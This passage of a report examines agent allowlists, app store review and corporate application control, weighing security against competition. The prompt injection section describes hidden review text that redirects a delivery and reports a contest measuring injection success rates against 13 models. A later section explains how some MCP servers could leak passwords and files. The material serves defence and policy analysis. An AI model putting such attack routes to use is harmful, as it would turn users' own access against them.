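# Platform Allowlists for AI Agents: Safety, Oversight and Competition

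## What an agent allowlist is and how to judge one

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as making purchases, sending messages or running code, as well as answering questions. An agent allowlist is a company's list of the agents that may act on its service, or of the outside tools that an agent may use. The company refuses everything else by default. App stores, employers, shops, payment networks and the makers of AI assistants use such restrictions and defend them as protection against malware, fraud and runaway software. Rivals and competition authorities reply that some of these restrictions also shut out competitors.

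### One grocery order, five places to refuse it

Suppose a woman tells the assistant on her phone to reorder last week's groceries and send them to her mother's house. She has an account with the shop and a valid card, but five other parties can still stop the order.

An assistant first needs access from the phone's operating system, because it can't shop in a store's app without reading the screen and tapping the buttons. Google gives this access to its own assistant, Gemini. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, the feature works on certain Pixel 10 and Samsung Galaxy S26 phones, for adults in the United States and Korea, and only in select apps. How much of Android competing assistants should be able to use is in dispute. *Agentic AI*, by Prompers, Ford and colleagues, noted in April 2026 that the European Commission had proposed measures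 to open Android to them.

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) require an agent to identify itself in every request it sends to the site. The agent must not imitate human typing or solve CAPTCHAs, and it must stay off the site if Amazon asks. Amazon can also limit any agent's access "at our sole discretion". A 2026 version of the terms still included the section on agents, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it*. Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, appears to have a similar policy. ConductAtlas' *Instacart Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary of the May 2026 terms, lists a ban on giving automated systems access to the service without Instacart's express authorization.

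The maker of the assistant may never have connected the shop at all. In OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, the company invites developers to send in apps for review, and only those that meet its quality and safety standards are eligible for publication. If the phone belongs to the woman's employer, the IT department may permit only the programs on its own list. (Google does not offer Gemini's screen control to anyone signed in with a work or school account in any case.)

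Payment is the last gate. Mastercard (2025) announced Agent Pay, a programme that requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay on a user's behalf, and planned to enable it for all its US cardholders by mid-November 2025. This gate is less complete than the others because the network may not detect an agent that uses a card already stored in the user's shop account.

### What the lists contain

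Definitions of "agent" vary, and the choice of definition determines who a rule applies to. Amazon's covers any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone, which would include a simple script with no AI in it. *AI agents* (July 2026), by France's Autorité de la concurrence, quotes the European Commission's definition, which describes software that operates without direct human control. An assistant that stops to let its user place the order easily fits Amazon's definition but only arguably fits the Commission's.

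A tool is an outside program, service or interface that an agent can call to read data or take an action, such as the shop's product search or its checkout. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a task, such as choosing a substitute when the usual bread is out of stock. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, created it. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

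Allowlists are much older than AI agents. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains them under their older name, whitelists. A whitelist lets known good programs run and blocks the rest, whereas antivirus software uses a blacklist, which blocks known bad programs and lets the rest run. Programs that nobody has judged yet can go on a graylist, and the system might then ask the user or alert an administrator. An unknown program runs under a blacklist until somebody catches it, but under an allowlist it has to wait for approval, whether it is malware or a good product from a three-person company.

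The admission regime is the set of rules, checks and appeals that determine whether an agent or tool gets onto the list, stays there or comes off. Anthropic, for instance, reviews software for its directories initially and again later, and developers must comply with future policy changes to stay listed. However, a directory is not always an allowlist. Anthropic's documentation also covers custom connectors, which users add themselves, so a developer left out of the directory loses visibility and a mark of trust but can still reach users.

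Public debate often conflates lists of agents, tools and client programs. Mastercard's register is a list of agents. The ChatGPT Directory lists tools and skills, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* set the requirements for both. Other companies list client programs, the applications that may call a service or an AI model from outside. Instacart (2024) controls clients by requiring an API key, a confidential code tied to one developer's account, to use its programming interface. A single grocery assistant can be an agent to Mastercard, a client to Instacart, and a tool if another assistant delegates the shopping to it. The consequences of refusal depend on the kind of list. A tool that one assistant's maker rejects may still reach people through another assistant, whereas an agent that a large shop rejects has no other way into that shop.

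### Admission and runtime control

Admission determines which agents a platform allows. Runtime controls are limits that apply while an agent acts, such as a permission, a confirmation step, a log or a sandbox (an area that seals a program off from the rest of the machine).

Gemini's grocery shopping has both. Google handles admission by choosing the apps, then runs the chosen app in a secure virtual window so that Gemini cannot reach the rest of the phone. Gemini may hand control back to the user for passwords, payment details and the final purchase, and Google designed it to ask before it changes a delivery address or messages the driver. The user can watch the task and stop it at any point. Google tells users that monitoring the task is their most important protection, and it holds them responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

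Careful admission cannot replace such controls, partly because what has been approved can change. Anthropic warns users that the developer of a connector (an MCP server that a user has linked to Claude) decides which tools it offers and can change them at any time. Anthropic also says it does not run these outside servers. A reviewer who approved a grocery connector in March knows little about what it does in June unless someone reviews it again.

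### Prompt injection

An approved agent can also do harm when no approved component has changed. In prompt injection, someone plants text in a page, file or message, and an agent mistakes it for instructions. In the grocery order, the text might be in a product review, hidden from the shopper, and tell the agent to send the delivery somewhere else. Google lists a changed delivery address as one possible result, along with an order placed without the user's confirmation. The phone, assistant, shop and card would all be genuine and on every relevant list, but the instruction would come from a stranger who didn't need to be on any list.

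In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C traces the weakness to how language models work. The developer's instructions and the outside material reach the model in a single prompt, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. It has no firm internal separation between commands and material to read. SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command, looks similar, but programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the input as data whatever it contains. David C knows of no equivalent for language models and thinks there may never be one.

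OpenAI has said much the same about attacks on its own AI browser, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security group OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", according to Poireault (2026) in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

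A large public contest measured this weakness. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), researchers at the security company Gray Swan AI and elsewhere report that 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models, in 41 scenarios that covered tool use, coding and operating a computer. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

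Newer models have since overtaken both, and the contestants were trying hard to break in, so these are not the odds an ordinary shopper faces. However, attackers can easily try again. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.5% would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 tries. The seventeenfold gap between the best and worst models also gives some support to admission checks, since a shop that tested agents for resistance before letting them in would learn something meaningful about them.

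David C's own advice is to limit what an agent can do once it is fooled. Filters that look for suspicious phrases fail because attackers can endlessly reword the phrases, so developers should put fixed limits, outside the model, on the actions it can take. One rule David C endorses is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent that had just read a stranger's product review could not then change the address until the shopper intervened. Such a limit applies equally to every agent, whoever built it.

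### Safety and competition

Allowlists have a good record in their original setting. Sedgewick and colleagues judged that well-configured ones stop most malware, and that they can do much better than antivirus software against new threats because they don't have to recognise a threat to block it. But they favour allowlists for centrally managed computers with a steady set of programs, and warn that the lists may need dedicated staff. They also prefer to identify a program by its publisher's digital signature together with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. An agent's tool often runs on someone else's server, where whoever maintains the list has no file to fingerprint. An agent allowlist can therefore keep out tools from unknown publishers, but it is a weaker defence against a trusted tool that becomes harmful.

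Allowlists also make someone answerable. PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* describes how Mastercard's tokens, which stand in for card details, leave a record of which agent made each purchase. That record helps a bank or shop resolve a disputed order. Whoever admits an agent can also revoke its access later. Being able to do so matters more for software than for people because, as Rinehart (2026) points out in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, a human shopper is slow, while an agent can run in many copies at once, at a volume that today's shops never planned for.

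The competition objection arises because the company that can admit agents and revoke their access may sell a rival product. One worry is self-preferencing, in which a platform gives its own product better access or treatment than rivals get. The G7 competition authorities' *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025) treats self-preferencing as a notable example of how dominant platforms can harm competition. Another worry is foreclosure, conduct that keeps rivals from reaching the customers or inputs they need to compete.

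*Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a 2025 report for the think tank CERRE, distinguishes foreclosure of AI agents by companies whose services they depend on from foreclosure by AI agents that have become the main route to customers. It considers the first the more immediate danger. (The DMA, or Digital Markets Act, is the EU law that sets advance duties for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers.) The Autorité de la concurrence sees risks in both directions. It says OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market for agents, and warns that companies that own operating systems, browsers or messaging services could restrict rivals' access to them. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues for agents under the user's own control, with open standards and market rules to stop platforms from shutting them out.

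Some reasons for refusal fall under neither heading. The Autorité notes that a shop can no longer see how its customers behave when they buy through an agent. A shop may object to this even if it has no agent of its own. A company may also have legitimate reasons to prefer its own software. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, observes that building AI into existing products may improve quality and lower costs.

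Rinehart discusses a proposal by Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas that would give users a right to deploy agents. The agent would have to work through the user's own browser and credentials, act only at the user's direction, identify itself, and collect no more data than the purchase needs. Rinehart thinks it is too early to force this on shops, because standards are not settled and the risks are poorly understood. He reports that most retailers have not banned agents outright. eBay forbids agents that buy for people, but Shopify allows them if a human reviews the purchase, and several large companies are writing shared protocols for agents and merchants. Such protocols support interoperability, the ability of one company's product to work with the functions of another's. The Autorité wants standards for agent shopping to be as open as security and reliability allow, which is a sensible aim but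 does not settle who decides how much openness security allows.

### Five questions for every case

The same rule can both improve safety and exclude competitors. If agents must identify themselves, a shop can trace a faulty agent, but it can also block a competitor's agent by name. Outsiders can seldom establish a company's motive, so it is more useful to ask how the restriction works.

1. Who decides? The grocery order had five possible deciders, and they do not all pay for their own mistakes. An employer that admits a bad tool suffers the damage. A platform that keeps out a good agent may lose nothing.

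2. By what published criteria? A developer can read Amazon's rule about naming the agent in each request, comply with it and prove it. Nobody can do that with "sole discretion". Publication alone may not settle much either: Anthropic publishes standards for its connectors directory and adds that meeting them does not guarantee a place.

3. Does the decider compete with the applicant? A yes does not show bad faith, but it is a reason to ask for clearer criteria and better evidence than one would ask of an employer choosing software for its own staff.

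4. How can the applicant contest a refusal? Written reasons, a deadline, and a second look by someone other than the original reviewer would all help. An application that nobody answers is in effect a refusal too, and one without reasons to dispute.

5. What evidence shows that harm falls? The number of applications a company has rejected shows only that it is rejecting them. Better evidence would compare fraud, malware or unwanted purchases with and without the restriction, and would set it against a milder rule, such as a confirmation step required of every agent. Shutting out all agents would also end the harm they do, so the comparison has to count the legitimate ones that the rule turned away.

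## App stores: what review catches and what it blocks

Apple opened its App Store in 2008, so app review has a much longer record than any allowlist of AI agents. Apple and Google each control a mobile operating system and run its main app store. They decide which developers and apps to admit, and they also sell apps and services that compete with some of those developers. Researchers and courts have examined this arrangement closely. However, the companies publish more about the apps they reject than about the harm caused by apps they approve.

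### From developer account to removal

A developer begins by opening an account. Apple turned down more than 138,000 enrolments in 2025 and closed 193,000 accounts over suspected fraud, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Google Play has had identity requirements for developers since 2023, 9to5Google reports.

The developer then submits the app. In its *App Review Guidelines*, Apple asks for a finished version, a working demo account if the app needs a login, and specific notes on every new feature. Apple scans the app for malware, a human reviewer examines it, and machine-learning tools compare it with similar apps. Apple also reviews updates, using machine-learning tools to flag suspicious changes. Google describes its protections for Play as AI-powered and multi-layered.

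A digital signature ties each app to its developer. On Android, according to *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020), the developer signs the app with a private key, and the phone accepts an update only if the same key signed it, so a stranger can't replace a bank's app with a fake update. But nearly all Android developers issue their own certificates, so the signature shows that two versions came from the same source without showing who that source is.

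Both companies can withdraw an app after approving it. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as harmless software, such as puzzles or calculators, and were then changed to commit fraud. Google can also disable software that people have already installed. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) reports that the Chrome browser now disables extensions (small add-on programs) that Google has labelled as malware.

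Developers can appeal a rejection to Apple's App Review Board, and Google takes appeals too. In both cases, the company that rejected the app also decides the appeal. Perkins Coie's *The Bug* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority was consulting on commitments from both companies about app review, app rankings and the use of non-public data.

Many of Apple's published rules are specific enough that developers can follow them and prove it, but others depend on the reviewer's judgment. Apple rejects content that it believes is "over the line", and explains the line by citing a judge's remark that he would know it when he saw it. According to MacRumors' *App Store Review Guidelines*, Apple added in June 2026 that it may remove apps in crowded categories if they fail to attract customers. This rule concerns quality and has little to do with safety.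 Google's *Building a safer Android and Google Play, together* (Forsythe and Aquino, 2025) acknowledged developers' "honest concerns on social media" and their wish for something simpler.

### What the stores count

Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, or about 22%. Its breakdown includes over 443,000 submissions rejected for privacy violations, over 371,000 for spam, copying or misleading users, and over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. These categories cover much more than malicious software, although Apple presents the rejections as action against it.

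Apple's developer news page, which carries *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, gives a far smaller number for the same year: more than 150,000 apps "with safety issues" kept from customers. This number can't be treated as an exact share of the larger one, because a developer can submit the same app several times and Apple doesn't define a safety issue there. Still, most rejections seem to have been for something other than danger to the user.

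Trends in these counts are also hard to interpret. Google kept 2.36 million rule-breaking apps off Play in 2024 and over 1.75 million in 2025. Developers may have submitted fewer bad apps, or Google may have missed more of them. Apple's rejections rose slightly, from nearly 2 million in 2024 (Apple, *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions*, 2025) to just over 2 million in 2025.

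All of these figures come from the stores' owners and cover only what the owners caught. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) reports Apple's numbers but adds that fraudulent or deceptive apps still sometimes get past review.

### A low rate and a large total

Kotzias and colleagues instead examined what was on people's phones. They used logs from 12 million Android devices that ran a security company's software between June and September 2019. For 412 million installs, they identified which program had put the app on the phone. They called an app unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, so the category includes nuisances such as aggressive advertising software as well as malware.

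| How the app reached the phone | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of apps from this source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Alternative app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Restored from a backup or old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Package installers, mostly manual installs | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Manufacturers' and carriers' bundled software | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
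| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

An app from an alternative store was about five times as likely to be unwanted as one from Play. But so many people use Play that it delivered about six and a half times as many unwanted installs as all the alternative stores combined. The rate matters to someone choosing where to download an app, but the remaining failures at Play matter more for reducing the total harm on Android, because most unwanted installs come from there.

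About 18% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app in four months. The true figure was probably higher, because the researchers had antivirus reports for only 13% of the app files.

It is less clear how much of Play's lower rate is due to review. People who install apps from websites may be looking for things that Play won't carry, such as pirated games, so the riskier sources probably also attract people who make riskier choices. Comparing the alternative stores is more informative. Amazon's had a rate of 0.7% and the phone maker Vivo's had 0.9%, both close to Play's, while the Iranian store Bazaar had 10.5% and Huawei's had 11.7%. An alternative store can therefore be about as safe as Play, but users can't assume that an unfamiliar one will be. The data are also seven years old and don't cover iPhones.

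Google's own comparison is more recent and more dramatic. Google (2025) reported "over 50 times more malware" among apps sideloaded from the internet (installed from outside the official store) than among those on Play. Bayton (2025), a specialist in company-managed Android devices, takes this as a rate, meaning that malware is 50 times more prevalent among sideloaded apps. Malwarebytes' *Developer verification* gives it as a total, saying that 50 times more malware comes from sideloaded sources. If Play delivered most of the malware on people's phones, the first claim could still be true, but the second could not.

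A store can have very little malware by its owner's definition and still distribute a lot of software that people would rather not have. In a forum thread from March 2026, creatonez quoted a later Google figure of over 90 times and replied that older people's phones fill up with pop-up advertising from apps they got on Play. That is only an anecdote, but it fits the older measurements. Of the 20 most widespread families of unwanted software that Kotzias and colleagues found, 17 were potentially unwanted programs rather than malware, and most of those were related to advertising.

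### Bad software that stayed for a year

Google also reviews extensions before they enter the Chrome Web Store. Extensions resemble an agent's tools more closely than most phone apps do, because many can read and change web pages where the user is logged in.

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) is based on daily copies of the store's contents since July 2020. By May 2023, Google had removed 10,426 extensions for containing malware. Together they had 280 million users, counting a person once for each extension they had. Google removed malicious extensions an average of 380 days after their last update, and one lasted eight and a half years.

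The malicious extensions that had any ratings scored a median of almost five out of five, about the same as harmless ones. Users can't see an extension copying their browsing history, so their ratings don't correct the store reviewers' mistakes.

Moreno and colleagues looked at why removal took so long. They collected 366,617 extensions over four years and searched for ones whose code and behaviour closely matched those of extensions Google had already taken down. They found 17,021 suspected rule-breakers still in the store, 86% of them identical or extremely similar to extensions Google had removed before. Hsu and colleagues had noticed the same thing on a small scale, in nine screenshot extensions that shared identical background code. Google removed three of them on three different dates over two months and left the other six.

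These numbers need to be read with care because most of the extensions in the largest groups that Moreno and colleagues examined only put a wallpaper on each new browser tab. The store forbids them mainly because publishers flooded it with copies. Google also labelled almost identical extensions inconsistently, as malware, a policy violation or a minor policy violation. That makes the figure of 280 million less reliable too, because Hsu and colleagues used Google's labels to decide what counted as malware.

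The finding about copies is more robust, and it suggests that Google could easily catch repeat offenders by comparing each submission with software it has already removed. This wouldn't make honest newcomers wait longer. Attackers also copy legitimate software, such as the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, so Moreno and colleagues would have a person check the matches. Copies are also a problem for scanners of agent skills.

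### What review adds to the operating system

Phones rely on runtime controls as well as review. The operating system runs each app in a sandbox and requires the user's permission before the app can use the camera or read contacts. These controls work the same way wherever the app came from. If they provide most of the protection, the case for a single store is much weaker.

Whether Apple's control over app distribution adds security was a central dispute when Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple for the right to distribute iPhone apps outside the App Store. Epic's security expert testified that the operating system provides most of the protection against malicious code. In her 2021 judgment, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple's control did add security, mainly by stopping social engineering, in which an app deceives its user. For example, a sandbox can't stop someone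 from typing a password into a fake banking app, even if it keeps that app away from the real one's files.

The judgment distinguished the two protections by the type of attack each one stops, but didn't estimate what percentage either stops. It also left open whether human reviewers have to work for the only store. Epic proposed a system closer to the Mac's, in which Apple can check an app and the developer can then distribute it anywhere. Apple won on this point, and in 2023 a federal appeals court agreed that Epic had not proved that a less restrictive system would work.

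### After other stores opened

Google did worse against Epic. A jury found against it, and the trial court concluded that it had illegally monopolised Android app distribution. The court ordered Google to open the Play Store to competing app stores and permit other payment systems. Perkins Coie reports that in September 2025 the appeals court refused to rehear the case and lifted the stay on that order.

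Under the order, Google could still screen rival stores and their apps using reasonable security measures, but if a rival challenged a requirement, Google would have to prove that it was strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. This puts the burden of proof on the platform, which holds the data on attacks. Without that data, a rejected developer can rarely show that a security rule is unnecessary.

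In the European Union, legislation brought the change. Since 2024, according to Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union*, developers there have been able to use alternative marketplaces, and Apple has also added distribution from a developer's own website. Apple still checks these apps, in a process it calls notarization, and its guidelines mark which rules apply to them. Notarized apps must not contain malware or hidden features, or record people without consent. They are exempt from most of the rules on offensive content, the rule that digital goods must go through Apple's payment system, and the ban on apps that create their own home screen. Apple has thus separated most of its security rules from its rules about taste and business, and it can enforce the security rules without running the only app store.

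There is little public evidence about what has happened to users since. Apple says that in a single month it prevented 2.9 million attempts to install or launch illicitly distributed apps. Those apps came from outside both the App Store and the approved marketplaces, so the count doesn't show whether the approved marketplaces are dangerous. A fair test would compare malware and fraud on European iPhones before and after 2024, with separate figures for each marketplace. Apple's fraud report for 2025 doesn't break its figures down by region or marketplace. The lack of a reported disaster is weak evidence that the new stores are safe, particularly if few people use them.

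Fees can deter developers from using alternative app stores even where the rules allow them. In August, Apple (2026) announced new terms that it says resolve its disagreements with the European Commission over alternative distribution. According to Apple's developer notices, a 5% commission on digital transactions in apps from outside the App Store replaces the old per-install fee from 1 October. Apple has also loosened the qualifications for running a marketplace. A competing store in Europe still has to attract developers while Apple takes a share of their sales.

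### Identity checks for Android developers

As courts and regulators were making Google open its app store, Google announced developer verification, a new requirement for apps from other stores and websites. Under this rule, a certified Android device, which comes with Google's own apps and its Play Protect scanner, installs an app only if it comes from a registered developer whose identity Google has confirmed. Google planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and then extend the requirement worldwide.

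Google compares verifying developers' identities to an ID check at an airport, which is separate from the search of a passenger's bags. It checks who made the app and doesn't review what the app does. Self-issued certificates already let a phone confirm that two versions of an app come from the same developer, but they don't establish who the developer is. With verification, Google would know.

The argument for the rule is that it would hinder repeat offenders. Google wants to stop people whose malware it has taken down from returning at once under another name, and Bayton expects verification to make returning much harder. The Chrome research supports this argument. Hsu and colleagues found that 30 developers had each published more than 100 malicious extensions. Kotzias and colleagues saw publishers spread their apps over many accounts, so they kept the rest if they lost one. But knowing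 a publisher's identity helps only if the store acts on it. Of the suspected rule-breakers that Moreno and colleagues found still in the store, 11% came from publishers that Google had already caught.

The objections are mostly about Google holding the register. F-Droid, a volunteer-run catalogue of open-source Android apps, said in September 2025 that the rule would end its project. It can't force developers to register with Google, and registering the apps under its own name would mean taking over their distribution rights. Some developers also have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as those who write tools for people under hostile governments. Google would also be registering developers who supply app stores it competes with.

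In November 2025, Google promised two concessions. Students and hobbyists would get a simpler account that let them distribute apps to a limited number of devices, and experienced users would be able to install unverified apps after a series of warnings. The second concession replaces an outright refusal with a milder runtime control for people willing to go through the steps. Too many warnings would work much like a ban, so whether this is a real alternative depends on how hard Google makes the process.

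The figure of 50 times more malware compares two sources of apps, so it doesn't show how many malicious developers would fail an identity check or pass one with a stolen or borrowed identity. Google could provide much better evidence of the rule's effect by publishing infection rates in the first four countries before and after the change, alongside rates in similar countries where the rule had not yet started.

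### Apps that change themselves

App review relies on the reviewer and the user seeing more or less the same program. This is less likely with AI agents, because an agent can write new code whenever its user asks for something new.

In March 2026, Apple began blocking updates to some popular "vibe coding" apps, which let people describe an app or a website in ordinary language and have AI agents build it. According to MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps*, which draws on reporting by The Information, Apple said the apps broke its rule against running code that changes an app's own functions or those of other apps.

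Under Apple's guideline 2.5.2, an app may not "download, install, or execute code" that introduces or changes features. Apple makes a narrow exception for apps that teach programming, as long as the user can see and edit all the code. Apple also applies the rule to notarized apps, so a developer in Europe can't avoid it by moving to another marketplace.

There is a sound safety reason for the rule. Apple removed 59,000 apps for changing after approval, which shows that some developers use a harmless version to get past review. But the rule also applies to app builders that openly say they generate software and so deceive nobody. Apple also has a commercial interest, because people who can make their own small apps may buy fewer from the App Store. Neither the safety reason nor the commercial interest proves why Apple blocked the updates.

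Under a milder rule, Apple could let generated code run inside the builder's own sandbox, with only the permissions the user has already given the builder, and require a fresh review before anyone distributed the result to other people. Apple already allows something like this for small web-based programs inside a larger app. These programs must follow the App Store's rules, and the host app may not give them access to the phone's native functions without Apple's permission, as Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use* explains. A sandbox would not stop a generated program from deceiving its user, which is the weakness the court identified in Epic v. Apple, but that risk is smaller when the user asked for the program.

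MacRumors reported that Apple was working on a system that would admit apps with AI agents while maintaining the company's security and privacy standards and preventing problems such as a rogue agent deleting a user's content. The report gave no details of how the system would work.

The rules Apple has published since then are more modest. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the April and June guidelines, and its summary lists changes on alternative distribution and child safety but none on downloaded code. In the autumn, after the release of iOS 27, Apple added guideline 2.5.19, which restates the ban on misrepresenting an app during review and then changing it, for instance by adding functions that were missing from the submitted version. Apple can remove offenders from the store and from its developer programme. The guideline is a clearer warning against fraud, but it doesn't specify how much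 an honest developer's agent may change.

Apple has been quicker to open other companies' apps to its own assistant. With the test version of iOS 27.3, any developer can make an app's content and actions available to Siri AI, the rebuilt Siri, through an interface called App Intents. Siri AI can then track a delivery or place an order inside the app, and developers can supply skills that let it combine several actions. Apple plans to accept finished apps in spring 2027 and says the terms and usage policies will follow, so developers are building for Siri AI before they know the conditions. MacRumors reported that some had already hesitated because they feared Apple would use the integration to collect new commissions. Apple told some of them that it planned none in the early stages but might charge fees later.

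The access runs in one direction. Apple's announcement lets Siri AI act in other companies' apps, and it offers nothing similar to a rival assistant that wants to act in those same apps. MacRumors reported before the launch that Apple planned to let people choose among several chatbots in Siri, where ChatGPT had been the only option. But ChatGPT's existing role was to produce text and images, and it could not read the user's email or other personal information. A choice of chatbots on those terms would give rivals a place to answer questions while Siri AI kept the ability to carry out tasks. (Google Play bars other companies' apps from controlling the screen autonomously, with similar consequences for rivals on Android.)

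Apple took a different approach on the Mac. Some developers ask for Full Disk Access, a permission meant for backup programs that exposes nearly everything on the computer, including mail, messages and browsing history. Apple says the risks will grow as AI agents become more capable, and that it will add controls so that people can grant this access only through "very explicit user action". An agent from an unknown company can still get the permission if its user explicitly approves it. This is much less restrictive than blocking the agent, but it is not quite neutral, because Siri AI has a built-in understanding of the user's personal context, while a rival may have to send its users through the new controls to get anything comparable.

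## Company allowlists for software and for agent tools

Unlike Apple or Google, an employer that decides which programs its staff may run usually sells no competing software, and it suffers the damage if it approves something harmful. Security teams call approving programs this way "application control", and companies now apply the same method to the tools their AI agents use.

### How a computer recognises an approved program

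Application-control software checks each program against the allowlist before the program starts. Sedgewick and colleagues describe the properties that an administrator can record for this check.

A software allowlist can identify programs by their location. If an administrator permits everything in a certain folder, a program there keeps running after a patch without anyone editing the list. But malware in that folder will run too, so the rule is safe only if only administrators can add files there. Identifying programs by file name is even less secure, because an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common harmless one.

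A rule can also permit everything that carries a certain publisher's digital signature. The administrator then has to edit the list only to add a new publisher or when a listed one changes its signing key. But the rule also admits products from that publisher that the employer doesn't want, and old versions with known security holes.

A cryptographic hash is the most exact way to identify a program on an allowlist, but every patch changes the hash. An administrator who is slow to update the list will block the patched program, leave the flawed version on the list, or both.

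Most products offer shortcuts. For example, an administrator can name the company's patching software as a trusted updater, and whatever it installs then joins the list automatically. This saves a lot of work, but anyone who takes over the updater can also add to the list. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend first running any allowlisting system in a monitoring mode, which logs unlisted programs without stopping them, so that the employer can see what the list would break.

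### How many organisations achieve it

Australia publishes some of the best figures. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, includes application control in its Essential Eight, a set of basic defences. It grades each defence from Level 0 to Level 3, and an organisation's overall level is that of its weakest defence. Since July 2022, government departments and similar bodies have had to reach Level 2 in all eight.

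ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports on a survey that 94% of federal bodies answered. In 2024–25, 48% of them had reached Level 2 for application control, and only 22% had reached Level 2 overall. The requirement doesn't bind all of them, because the survey also covers government-owned companies and other corporate bodies. Old technology is one reason the numbers are low, since 59% said it had hampered their work on the Essential Eight.

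The application control figure had been 57% two years earlier and then fell to 36%. In November 2023, ASD raised the standard for Level 2, which now includes a yearly review of the rules and Microsoft's recommended block list, so the fall doesn't mean that these bodies had become careless.

ASD tightened the rules because attackers were increasingly "living off the land", which means using legitimate programs already on the computer. An allowlist does little to stop this, because the employer has approved those programs and its staff need them. For example, software that lets an administrator run commands on many machines is just as useful to an intruder. Microsoft's block list therefore includes legitimate programs that an organisation should forbid unless it needs them, and a well-maintained allowlist now contains a block list too.

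Scripts cause a similar problem. Sedgewick and colleagues note that some allowlisting products can only permit or block a scripting language as a whole. Once an employer approves the program that runs the scripts, that program will run any script it is given. An AI agent resembles that program, because the employer approves it once but its later behaviour depends on the text it reads.

There is much less evidence about how far application control reduces harm. ASD bases its advice on threat intelligence, incident response and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. These sources are good grounds for recommending a defence but don't measure its effect. In the year when the share of bodies at Level 2 for application control rose from 36% to 48%, the number of incidents that federal bodies reported and ASD responded to went from 406 to 408. This doesn't show that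 the defence fails, since attacks may have increased, and only 35% of the bodies said they reported at least half of their incidents to ASD. ASD also publishes only combined results, so outsiders can't compare break-ins at bodies that reached Level 2 with break-ins at those that didn't. A program that never starts can't do damage, but these figures don't show how many attacks the lists prevented.

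Future figures may be hard to compare with these. In October 2026, ASD launched the ASD Essentials as an evolution of the Essential Eight, and will maintain both during a transition. Under the new framework, organisations will report on their security area by area, according to iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*.

### What an employer approves when it approves a tool

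For AI agents, a company's allowlist usually contains MCP servers and extensions that add functions to a program such as a code editor. Makers of coding agents let administrators set this list centrally. In late 2025, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, said administrators could permit or forbid MCP servers by name, web address or the command that starts them, using settings that users could not override. GitHub let organisations restrict its assistant, Copilot, to servers in a registry of their choice. At that time Copilot recognised a server by its name or ID, which, like a file name, doesn't establish which code will run.

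Approving a tool often gives it more power than its description suggests. Many MCP servers run as programs on the employee's computer. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a server can typically access every file the employee can open. When the agent wants to use a tool, the employee may be asked to approve the call, but doing so doesn't confine the server to the files mentioned in the request.

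Anthropic's own server for Git, a system that records the versions of a software project, had a security flaw. One of its tools marks files for inclusion in the next saved version, and another shows the changes in the marked files. The first tool accepted files from outside the project, so the second could reveal their contents, including passwords. An employer that allowed the server because it trusted Anthropic would still have been exposed to the flaw.

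Huang and colleagues sorted 4,806 servers by purpose and found that 787, or 16%, could reach files although their main purpose was something else. Many of these have a legitimate reason to do so, such as a memory tool that saves its notes, so the researchers used the count only to decide where to look further. They then confirmed 150 vulnerable cases. In each, the attack worked on an unprotected computer but failed inside a sandbox, where the tool still did its normal job.

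This means that employers can sometimes remove the danger and keep the tool. But it doesn't show how often a sandbox would fail, because Huang and colleagues counted only cases that the sandbox had contained.

### When an approved tool changes

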